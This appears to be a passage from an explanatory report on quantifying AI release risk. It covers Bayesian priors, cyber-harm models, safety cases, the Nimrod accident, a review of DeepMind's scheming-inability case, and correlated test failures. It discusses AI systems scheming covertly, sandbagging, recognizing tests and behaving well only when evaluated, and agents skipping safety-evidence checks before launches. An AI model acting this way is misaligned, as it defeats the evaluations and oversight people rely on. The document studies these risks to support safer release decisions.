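Each method also has a logical defect, as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains. With linear pooling, updating on new evidence before pooling can give a different result from updating afterward. For example, if two experts have priors of 2% and 38%, the average is 20%, which three clean suites lower to 0.39%. If each expert updates first, the average is 0.49%. Logarithmic pooling gives 0.17% in either order, but it has a different defect. When two kinds of flaw cannot occur together, pooling the probability of each and adding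 the results can give a different answer from pooling the probability that either occurs. No formula avoids both problems. Some statisticians consider this harmless, since a pooled probability is nobody's belief.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that logarithmic pooling typically does better on real forecasts, perhaps because it gives more weight to an expert's very low probability. This is a doubtful advantage in a safety decision, because one reviewer who is wrongly certain that a model is safe, and gives a zero probability that it is unsafe, would make the pooled probability zero. A developer that wants a lone worried reviewer to count should use the linear pool, or at least calculate both and find out why they differ.

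### The worst prior that fits the stated beliefs

So far the prior has been a single number, but a full analysis of failure rates needs a curve that gives a probability for every possible rate. Few experts can honestly supply one, and analysts often choose a curve that is mathematically convenient, which adds assumptions nobody holds. When a system has few or no recorded failures, those assumptions can largely determine the result.

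Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by using only the beliefs the assessor can defend. The analyst considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and reports the least favourable result. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) credits Bishop and colleagues with introducing the method in 2011 for safety-critical software. Littlewood, Povyakalo, Strigini, Zhao and others have since extended it.

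Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to self-driving cars. Their assessor has confidence θ, before any road tests, that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to claim that the rate is at most some higher value r. They prove that the worst prior puts all its probability on just two rates. With no failures in n trials, one is ε itself, the worst rate that the stated belief allows. The other is just above r, where an unacceptable system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. The confidence in the claim is then at least

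θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − r)^n].

Suppose Model M's developer is 80% confident that the model commits a serious violation on at most 0.1% of tasks. After 300 tasks without a serious violation, the developer can be at least 98% confident that the rate is at most 1%. But the same tests raise the developer's minimum confidence that the rate is at most 0.2% only from 80% to 84%. Raising it to 95% would take about 1,560 violation-free tasks in total.

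The method gives a conservative result only if its inputs are conservative. With a self-driving car, the initial 80% might come from simulations and from checks on a simple subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop, but a developer of a language model has less to base it on. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, also stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. For example, the worst-case prior for a limit on the failure rate is not the worst-case prior for the chance of completing the next 1,000 tasks without a failure. They add that small departures from independent trials can change the results significantly.

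### Two models of cyber risk

The other uncertain input is L. Several groups have tried to estimate the harm that AI could do by breaking an attack into steps and putting a number on each. Murray and colleagues built nine such models in a project of SaferAI, a research organisation, for attacks ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each one,

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

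They split the chance of success into the steps of an attack, such as getting into a network and then moving through it, and assume that the attacker must succeed at every step. Experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. The researchers link the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which quantities depend on which. They then use Monte Carlo simulation, drawing random values from each expert's ranges many times, to get a spread of possible totals.

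Some inputs are very rough. They used three methods to estimate how many times a year a ten-person ransomware group attacks small businesses, and got 150, 350 and 400. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. With their working figures of 200 such groups and a 10% chance of success, that makes 4,000 successful attacks a year, with a range of 1,500 to 10,000. This range doesn't include uncertainty about the number of groups or the chance of success.

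In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated harm was higher with the AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. Human experts estimated only the ransomware scenario, because doing so took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. For the other eight, the team had a language model play five different experts. When the team also tried this method on the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

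The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system's abilities. A developer choosing between general and restricted release would have to add a factor for how often attackers get past the safeguards, which is the factor this choice affects most.

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, studied a narrower danger, malicious programs that spread by themselves and destroy data. They asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) how likely a worm would be to cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the powerful attack code such worms need. The median expert said 41%, about 3.5 times the figure without that ability. The median superforecaster said 15%, about three times the figure without it.

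Without the added AI ability, the experts' answers implied expected damage of $2.4 billion a year from the first major worm, with a 90% interval from $470 million to $12 billion. The top of that interval is about 25 times the bottom, compared with about 70 times for the superforecasters.

Uncertainty this wide does not always prevent a decision. If Model M's developer thought L was between 10 and 250 times B, the threshold would be between 9.1% and just under 0.4%, and Model M would pass at both ends, though only barely at the higher loss. The formula uses the average value of L, which a few very large possible losses can raise well above the median. If L follows a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with a median of 50 times B and a 90% interval from 10 to 250, its average is about 81 times B. Using this average instead of the median lowers the threshold from 2% to about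 1.2%.

### Whether to run one more test

Another test is worth running only if its result could change the decision and the expected improvement is greater than the test's cost. Economists call this expected improvement the value of information. The table shows this value for Model M before any testing, with a prior of 20% and L equal to fifty times B. The developer releases the model only if every suite is clean and the chance of a flaw is below the threshold.

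| Suites planned | Chance of a flaw if all are clean | Decision if all are clean | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | Do not release | 0 |
| 1 | 5.9% | Do not release | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5% | Release | 0.18B |
| 3 | 0.4% | Release | 0.64B |
| 4 | 0.1% | Release | 0.76B |
| 5 | 0.02% | Release | 0.79B |

Running only one suite is worth nothing, because the developer would hold the model back whatever the result. The third suite adds the most value, and the fifth adds only about 0.03B, so a developer should skip the fifth if its expense and delay would outweigh that gain. These figures depend on each new suite being able to catch flaws that the others missed.

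The same reasoning applies within a test. Kher and colleagues found that they could estimate a model's reliability with fewer runs by using each new run on the prompt whose outcome was least certain, instead of dividing the runs evenly among the prompts.

A developer that lets AI agents handle part of a release also needs to know whether the agents look for evidence before acting. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) put four models in charge of simulated launches in fields such as healthcare and cybersecurity. Each model could inspect safety evidence first or launch immediately. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. Inspecting the evidence deducted up to 60 points, and in some scenarios it could instead trigger a review that might cancel the project.

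If every problem caused a failure and inspection found every problem, inspecting would be worth 150 points times the chance of a problem. That is 15 points at a 10% chance and 105 points at 70%, so an agent trying to maximize its points would give up 30 points to inspect only in the second case.

When a named report was available, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected in 96% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and o3 in 48%. Severity had a large effect. For example, o3 inspected 15% of the time when the possible problem was negligible and 89% when it was serious. Raising the chance of a problem from 10% to 70% changed each model's inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points. This is partly reasonable, since a negligible problem isn't worth inspecting for, however likely it is.

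In a follow-up experiment, Tafveez took cases in which a model had skipped inspecting the evidence and raised the stated chance of a problem to 70%. Opus 4.8 changed its decision in 66% of its cases, compared with 30% for Sonnet 4.6, 19% for GPT-5.5 and 9% for o3. Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the higher probability in more than 90% of its explanations, even though it usually kept its original decision. Removing the cost of inspection changed the decision in at least 91% of cases for every model.

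These were selected cases in an artificial setting, and the prompts told the models that evidence was available, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would notice by itself that something was missing. The results still give developers good reason to specify which tests an agent must run, and not to rely on the agent's claim that it has weighed the probabilities.

### The objection from false precision

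Model M's 0.4% comes from an invented prior and an invented pass rate. It still looks like a measurement, and a committee might trust it more than an honest "probably fine". Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that numbers for deeply uncertain risks "can convey a misleading sense of precision", so they publish wide intervals and call their results order-of-magnitude guides.

A commenter on SaferAI's LessWrong post argued more specifically that experts may agree on narrow questions, such as the chance of completing one step of an attack, and still disagree about the total harm. A model built from their narrow answers doesn't show that disagreement, because the organisers chose its structure. It may also leave out something decisive, such as attackers rushing into a profitable crime or defenders spending more to stop it. The commenter would ask experts directly about the total harm.

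SaferAI answered that experts find narrow questions easier and may each imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one, but it acknowledged that it had not tested which method was more accurate. The worm study used both methods, and its direct answers were not obviously better. Experts and superforecasters estimated that worms would cause about ten times as much total yearly damage as the historical record suggests, even without any new AI ability. Halstead and Righetti found those estimates implausible.

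The main reply to the objection is that a decision to release depends on a probability whether or not anyone writes it down. If a committee thinks the harm from releasing a flawed model would be fifty times the benefit of releasing a sound one, and releases the model anyway, it is acting as if the chance of a flaw were below 2%. Nobody can check that judgment until the committee states it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that building a risk model is useful even before anyone fills in the numbers, because it exposes hidden assumptions and gaps in the evidence.

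SaferAI's main precedent is nuclear power. When American regulators began their first full calculation of reactor risk, an adviser asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Critics attacked the resulting 1975 report, and the regulator partly rejected it in 1979. But the report had found that much of the danger came from seemingly minor events rather than the dramatic failures regulators had focused on, and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 began with such an event. Regulators later set a numerical limit on how often a reactor's core could be damaged, at less than once in 10,000 years of operation. The precedent supports writing down assumptions more than it supports trusting the first estimates. Nuclear engineers also had data on how often pumps and valves failed, while AI developers lack comparable data for most of their inputs.

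A developer can avoid much of the false precision by reporting how far each input would have to move to change the verdict, instead of a single probability. If only one input changes, Model M fails when the prior is above 56%, when L is more than 256 times B, or when a flawed model would pass each suite more than 43% of the time. Reviewers who cannot agree on an exact prior may still agree that it is below 56%. It is harder to be sure that a flawed model's pass rate is below 43%, especially if Model M may have recognized the tests.

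The developer should also record its inputs before the results arrive, for the same reason it should set a gate's threshold in advance. If L were 1,000 times B, Model M would fail with a prior of 20% and pass with a prior of 5%, and a developer that wanted to release the model could probably find an argument for 5%.

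## Writing the judgment as an argument

The 0.4% chance of a flaw in Model M assumes that the model behaves in use as it did in the tests, but this assumption does not appear in the formula. In a safety case, the developer has to write such assumptions down as claims and defend them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. It adds that deployment comes in many types and degrees, so a developer needs to state which one it is arguing for.

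### Claims, warrants and defeaters

A safety case starts from one top claim, such as "general release of this model does not pose an unacceptable risk of serious harm". The author breaks it into sub-claims that together should establish it, and keeps dividing those until each of the lowest claims rests directly on evidence. Every step needs a warrant, the reason the sub-claims or evidence establish the claim above them. For example, a test score supports a claim about real use only if the test resembles real use. A defeater is a reason to doubt any part of the argument, including a warrant.

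*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) includes a checklist of common defeaters. Some are logical faults. An author might define "uplift", the extra help a model gives an attacker, more strictly near the top of the argument than lower down, or cite a test whose designers assumed that AI systems lack the ability in question. Others come from bias, such as testing for a dangerous skill with an unusually hard task, which makes the model look harmless.

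### A small case for Model M

Model M's developer could support a claim about general release with four sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Warrant | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users cannot get serious help with harm | Safeguard and biology tests, 0.85 and 0.90 | Testers tried as hard as real attackers will | Someone finds a new jailbreak |
| The model commits serious violations on at most 1% of tasks | 300 clean tasks | The model behaves in use as it does in tests | The model recognized the tests |
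| The monitor catches at least 90% of violations | It caught 82% of planted ones | Planted violations resemble real ones | The evidence contradicts the claim |
| Ordinary mistakes do not cause serious harm | Reliability score, 0.90 | A consistent model makes few harmful mistakes | One rare mistake could do great damage |

The developer also needs a warrant for the step from these four claims to the top one. It has to argue that the four claims cover every serious harm pathway, and that the violations the monitor misses are tolerable. At the limits in the table, the monitor could miss 1,000 violations per million tasks. Many readers might reject the case at this point. Under the minimum rule or a weighted average, the developer could use the 90% requirement without ever arguing that this many missed violations is tolerable.

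The failed monitor makes the third sub-claim false, which leaves the top claim unsupported however good the other evidence is. The developer could improve the monitor and test it again on fresh violations. Alternatively, the developer could restate the sub-claim at 82% and strengthen the sub-claim about the violation rate. To keep missed violations at 1,000 per million, that rate would have to be below about 0.56%, and showing this would take about 540 clean tasks instead of 300. The developer could also argue for a narrower deployment instead of general release, with evidence about that deployment.

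The extra clean tasks would not help if Model M recognized the tests. The developer would then need another kind of evidence, such as a record of how the model behaves in real work inside the company. The developer could also lower the monitoring requirement to 80%, but it would then have to write that 2,000 missed violations per million tasks are acceptable.

The reliability score has little bearing on this argument, although it had the same weight as biological risk in the average. A model can complete ordinary tasks consistently and still make a few very harmful mistakes.

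### What an argument adds to a formula

An author can put a jailbreak test, a count of incidents and a specialist's written opinion in the same case without converting them to one scale, because each item only needs a warrant that ties it to a claim. The author can quote METR's "unlikely" unchanged and include the terms of access beside it, to help readers decide how much weight to give METR's judgment.

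The author can also state the conditions on which the conclusion depends. Barrett and colleagues study a template by Goemans and colleagues for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Developers can't test a model for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on a quick response. The developer claims that it would take the model offline within seven days of a new kind of AI-enabled attack, allowing one day to detect the attack, five to update the safety case and one to switch the model off. If detection turned out to take three days, a reader could trace which conclusions no longer hold.

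Such conditions are useful only if someone keeps checking them. If Anthropic had listed "the biology filters are on for all traffic" as a claim that needed current evidence, someone might have found the eleven-month gap sooner.

A safety case also keeps a record of doubts. If a reviewer worries that Model M recognized it was being tested, the author can attach that worry to the warrant it calls into question and leave it there until someone answers it. When a developer uses a weighted average instead, the worry is lost unless it changes a number.

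### Confidence shrinks as claims multiply

Whoever decides on the release will still want to know how likely the argument is to be right. This probability is separate from any probability in the claim itself. Barrett and colleagues compare it to the reliability of a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunny days come true 95% of the time. Similarly, Model M's developer might be 95% confident that the violation rate is at most 1%. A bolder claim, such as a rate of zero, would usually deserve less confidence.

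Barrett and colleagues tried two ways of calculating an overall figure from a probability for each part of the argument. The product method multiplies the probabilities, treating the parts as independent and all necessary. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts about the parts and subtracts the total from 1, which gives the lower Fréchet bound. Barrett and colleagues list independence among the second method's assumptions, but the bound holds whether or not the parts are independent.

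They applied both methods to the seven-day claim, using illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three time limits. Multiplying these gives 43%, and doubts about the four warrants lower this to about 20%. The sum-of-doubts method gives zero because the doubts add up to more than 100%. To reach 95% overall, each of the seven parts would need a probability of about 99.3% under either method.

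A real case has many more than seven parts. Someone who is 95% confident in each of 20 independent claims can be only 36% confident that all of them are true, the same result as for gates. A case with 100 independent parts would need about 99.95% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such confidence in claims about the future.

Some of this shrinkage is justified, since more things have to go right. But a developer can also get a lower figure just for setting out its argument in more detail. Suppose one developer is 95% confident in the single claim that its monitoring works. Another splits the claim into three (the monitor sees all traffic, it flags violations, and staff act on the flags) and is 97% confident in each. The product is 91%, so the more thorough case gets the lower figure, even though a reader has better reason to trust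 it. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who proposed both methods, allow the analyst to adjust the result by hand to compensate. However, a developer under pressure to release could use the adjustment to reach whatever figure it needed.

More elaborate methods avoid some of these assumptions. A Bayesian network can represent claims that depend on one another. Dempster-Shafer theory lets an analyst separate disbelief from ignorance, for example by assigning 60% to the monitor working and 10% to it failing, and leaving 30% uncommitted. An author can also support one claim with two different arguments. If each has an 80% chance of being sound, independently of the other, there is a 96% chance that at least one is sound.

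It is doubtful whether any such method gives trustworthy figures. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed 12 proposals, by Rushby's (2017) count. They knew of little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results when working safety engineers used it. Proponents had usually worked through an example in which the calculation gave a plausible answer, without running a controlled experiment or studying past cases. Such an example is weak support when the proponent chooses it. Graydon and Holloway also produced counterexamples.

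Still, engineers have a use for a measure of confidence. Rushby gives the example of DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software that requires less work where a failure would matter less. The most critical software has to meet 71 objectives, 33 of them with independent checking. For software two levels less critical, the total falls only to 62, but the number with independent checking falls to 8. Without a measure of confidence, nobody can tell how much assurance is lost by omitting those checks.

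### Answering the doubts before counting them

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging safety cases, addresses logic before numbers. As Barrett and colleagues describe it, every step must be deductive, meaning that a claim must be true if its sub-claims and warrant are. The author then weighs the evidence by asking whether it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, as in Bayes' rule. Meanwhile, critics search for defeaters. As long as one remains open, the claim it affects and every claim above it count as unsupported.

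This is as strict as the minimum rule, because a single open defeater blocks the top claim. The developer can refute the defeater, change the model or the argument, or assess the risk and accept the defeater as a residual doubt. Accepting it brings back much of the discretion that the strict logic was meant to remove, and Barrett and colleagues found no method in Assurance 2.0 for assessing that risk. In their cyber example, the doubt is whether monitoring would detect a new kind of attack in time. To accept the doubt, experts would have to estimate the harm from an attack that nobody has imagined, but the template relies on monitoring because nobody can make that estimate.

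Bloomfield and Rushby would use probabilities mainly for less critical systems, and cautiously even there. For a model that could cause a catastrophe, their approach therefore produces an argument and a list of accepted doubts, which cannot be compared with a numerical release threshold such as the 2% in the Bayesian example.

The search for defeaters is also unlikely to succeed if everyone involved wants the case to hold up. Barrett and colleagues would divide the work as a court does. The people who write the case argue that the model is safe, and reviewers, first inside the company and then outside it, try to prove them wrong. Barrett and colleagues mention an external review of a missile defense system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved said the reviewers found it partly because they did not start with a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

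### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review*, an inquiry for the British government, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

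Many of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so work on its safety case became a matter of paperwork and ticking boxes. But Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* reports that the accident could be traced largely to flawed design changes from 1969, 1979 and 1989, and that earlier incidents should have served as warnings. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the accident (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*).

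Thirty years of flying, like a test suite with no failures, put an upper limit on how often such a fire could happen, but it did not show whether the design could cause one. The team treated this record as the answer to the question they were supposed to investigate, and their independent adviser did not prevent the mistake. An AI developer that has already planned a launch, and whose earlier models caused no disaster, could easily do the same.

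*Zen and safety cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists other faults, including bureaucratic length, obscure language, little input from the aircraft's operators and audits that checked only the process. Haddon-Cave's review recommended calling the documents "risk cases" instead. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. A new name would probably not have helped much if the people writing the documents still believed that the aircraft was safe.

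### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that tests on stand-in tasks showed the model lacked at least one of these. (An argument like this is weaker if one flaw in the testing could undermine both halves.)

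*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of that safety case using Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the top claim at the start and could comment on a draft. Each reviewer first read the case and noted concerns alone, to avoid groupthink. The team then made its own list of ways the model could cause severe harm, checked the logic of every step in the argument, weighed the evidence, and wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that the safety case is inadequate.

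The reviewers found the top claim too vague to assess. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the case, so the reviewers used their own definition: a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The case covered "internal deployment", but it was unclear whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

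The reviewers' most damaging objection was to the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. Google DeepMind had reasoned that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause it. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

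CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. In both cases, one harmful change got through ordinary checks, so a scheming model that made such a change on purpose might not need much stealth. Neither case tests this directly, because nobody was trying to hide anything.

The test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. The reviewers did not put numbers on this, because the likelihoods would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They also objected that Google DeepMind had not proved that the model wasn't sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, though this may be more than any developer can prove at present. A more practical objection was that the case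 did not specify what new behavior would invalidate it, even though developers are working to improve some of the abilities the model had to lack for the case to hold.

The other two counter-cases concerned human oversight and the company's own processes. The first was that AI systems can work faster than people and produce more than people can realistically review, so a comparison with human employees may be too reassuring. The second was that in aviation or nuclear power, testing the product is never enough without evidence that the organisation works safely.

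Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as exploratory research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, and many of the gaps they found matter less if it was research. If Google DeepMind relied on it for the release, it did so with open doubts that would have ruled out approval under Assurance 2.0. The reviewers praised the case for being unusually explicit about its structure and some of its own weaknesses. Some of their findings reflect their own method, which Bloomfield helped to create. For example, they marked the case down for departing from their preferred notation, which should matter much less to a decision-maker than the CrowdStrike example.

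### Starting the argument earlier

Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers write their safety cases too late. In Britain, where the nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, engineers are supposed to start the case when they start the design and maintain it until the system goes out of use. An aircraft engine is safe because of careful decisions throughout its development, of which testing is only one part. Safety cases for AI mostly argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues would also include earlier decisions, such as changes to training that limit the model's weapons-related capabilities. They warn that a case without these decisions could become the kind of "paper safety" that failed to protect the Nimrod.

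The comparison with engines is limited because engineers can predict an engine's behavior from its design much better than developers can yet predict a language model's behavior from its training. Developers will therefore have to rely more on tests. But Model M shows why the objection matters. All the evidence in its case comes from tests of the finished model and its safeguards, so when the monitor fails, the developer has no earlier design decision to rely on.

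Another critic, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. The Nimrod safety case supports both sides, since the people who wrote it reasoned badly, but did so by neglecting the search for hazards that a safety case is supposed to involve.

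In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed starting earlier, by requiring developers to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

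*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu Shuqing on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the review would work. Someone who didn't write the argument looks for flaws in it and independently assesses the risk in a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including research leaders, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the argument, and any one of them can stop the training run. Auditors get enough access to check that the argument is accurate. If staff discover something that could invalidate it, such as a new security vulnerability, they must activate a plan to pause every affected run.

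OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them. The dissent report resembles the division of roles that Barrett and colleagues recommend, although its author works for the same company as the people it criticizes. The individual vetoes also make the review of an argument work much like a minimum rule applied to people. If Model M's developer used the same procedure for releases, one senior reviewer who thought the failed monitor left a gap in the argument could block the model, even if all the others were satisfied.

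## Tests and safeguards that fail together

Model M's safety case notes that the model may have recognized the tests, which would cast doubt on all three clean suites. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one problem defeats several tests or safeguards at once. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

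### Model M with a shared blind spot

The earlier calculation gave a flawed model a 25% chance of passing each suite, independently of the others, and put the chance of a flaw after three clean suites at 0.4%. Suppose instead that a flawed model has a 50% chance of recognizing all three suites as tests, and that it then behaves well and passes them all. If it doesn't recognize them, it passes each with probability 0.25 as before. The chance that a flawed model passes all three is now

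0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25³ ≈ 0.508,

instead of 1/64. The odds of a flaw after three clean suites are 1/4 × 0.508, which is a probability of about 11%. Out of 640 models like Model M, 128 would be flawed. Of those, 64 would recognize the suites and pass, and one of the other 64 would pass by luck. All 512 sound models would pass too, so 65 of the 577 models with a clean record would be flawed.

With a loss fifty times the benefit, release is still justified only if the probability of that loss is below about 2%. The probability is now above that threshold, so the decision changes from release to do not release. Even the restricted release considered earlier made sense only up to a probability of about 5.7%.

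| Chance that a flawed model recognizes the suites | Chance of a flaw after 3 clean suites | After 30 clean suites | Verdict after 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% | Almost zero | Release |
| 5% | 1.6% | 1.2% | Release |
| 10% | 2.8% | 2.4% | Do not release |
| 50% | 11.3% | 11.1% | Do not release |
| 100% | 20% | 20% | Do not release |

The decision changes once the chance that the model recognizes the test suites exceeds about 6.5%. Adding more suites of the same kind barely helps, because a model that recognizes three of them will probably recognize thirty.

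The other rules do no better. Model M's alignment score is 0.95 whether or not it recognized the tests, so the average stays at 0.83, and the minimum rule would approve Model M as soon as the developer fixed the monitor. The minimum rule protects against a bad model only if at least one test gives a low score. Suppose a model's true value is 0.55 on all five dimensions, the threshold is 0.60, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.05. Each score then has about a 16% chance of reaching the threshold. All five reach it about once in 10,000 times if their errors are independent, but about 16% of the time if they all contain the same error, perhaps because one AI judge graded everything too generously.

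### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Software engineers met this problem with N-version programming, a method for making critical programs more reliable. Separate teams each write a version of a program from the same specification, and the versions vote on each answer. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. Engineers hoped that the versions would fail independently because separate teams had written them.

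Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is unlikely. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write to one specification, and let θ(x) be the proportion of them that fail on input x. A difficult input has a high θ. If someone picks two programs independently and at random, the chance that both fail on a given input is θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use, one program fails with probability E[θ] and both fail with probability E[θ²]. The variance of θ is E[θ²] − (E[θ])², so

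P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is never negative, so assuming independence can only make two programs look safer than they are on average. The assumption is correct only if all inputs that occur in use are equally difficult.

For example, suppose one input in ten is difficult, and 10% of programs fail on each difficult input. No program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 1% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in 10,000, but here they do so on one in 1,000. The rate is higher because both teams found the same inputs difficult, even though neither copied the other.

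The same reasoning applies to test suites if x is a kind of flaw and θ(x) is the chance that a suite misses it. Suppose a quarter of flaws are subtle, and a suite misses these 85% of the time and the others 5% of the time. The average miss rate is 25%, as in the original calculation for Model M, but three suites would all miss a flaw about 15% of the time instead of 1.6%, and the chance of a flaw after three clean results would be 3.7%. That chance is high enough to prevent release, even though no model recognized a test.

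### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran every program on a million more tests.

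Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. The published test statistic implies that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

The most striking pair of programs came from different universities. One failed 2,297 times and the other 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times. A system that failed only when both programs failed would still have failed about a third as often as the better program alone. With independent failures, it would have failed less than 1/400 as often.

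About half the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. The most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others. Using programmers from two universities did not help much, since every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both.

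The experiment used only one problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the assumption of independent failures predicts, not that it was useless. Some of its supporters attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that critics had described their work inaccurately.

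Independence is also hard to prove by testing. If two safeguards each miss one attempt in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss about one attempt in a million. To show with 95% confidence that joint misses are no more common than that, a developer would need about three million attempts without one. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about extremely reliable software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They found that experiments could not justify assuming independence, and that the subjective arguments for it were too weak to treat it as an axiom.

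### The beta factor

Engineers who can't assume independence often use the beta-factor model. It splits each safeguard's failures into two parts. A fraction β comes from a shared cause that defeats every safeguard at once, and the rest are independent. If n safeguards each miss a proportion q of attempts, and q is small, the chance that an attempt gets past all of them is about

βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ.

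Three safeguards that each miss 10% of attempts would let through 1 in 1,000 if they failed independently. If a tenth of each one's failures are shared by all three, the shared failures let through 10 in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). The remaining failures, if independent, add about 0.7 in 1,000 (0.09³ ≈ 0.0007), for a total of about 11 in 1,000.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Three safeguards, misses per 1,000 | Four safeguards, misses per 1,000 |
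|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 10.7 | 10.1 |
| 50% | 50.1 | 50.0 |

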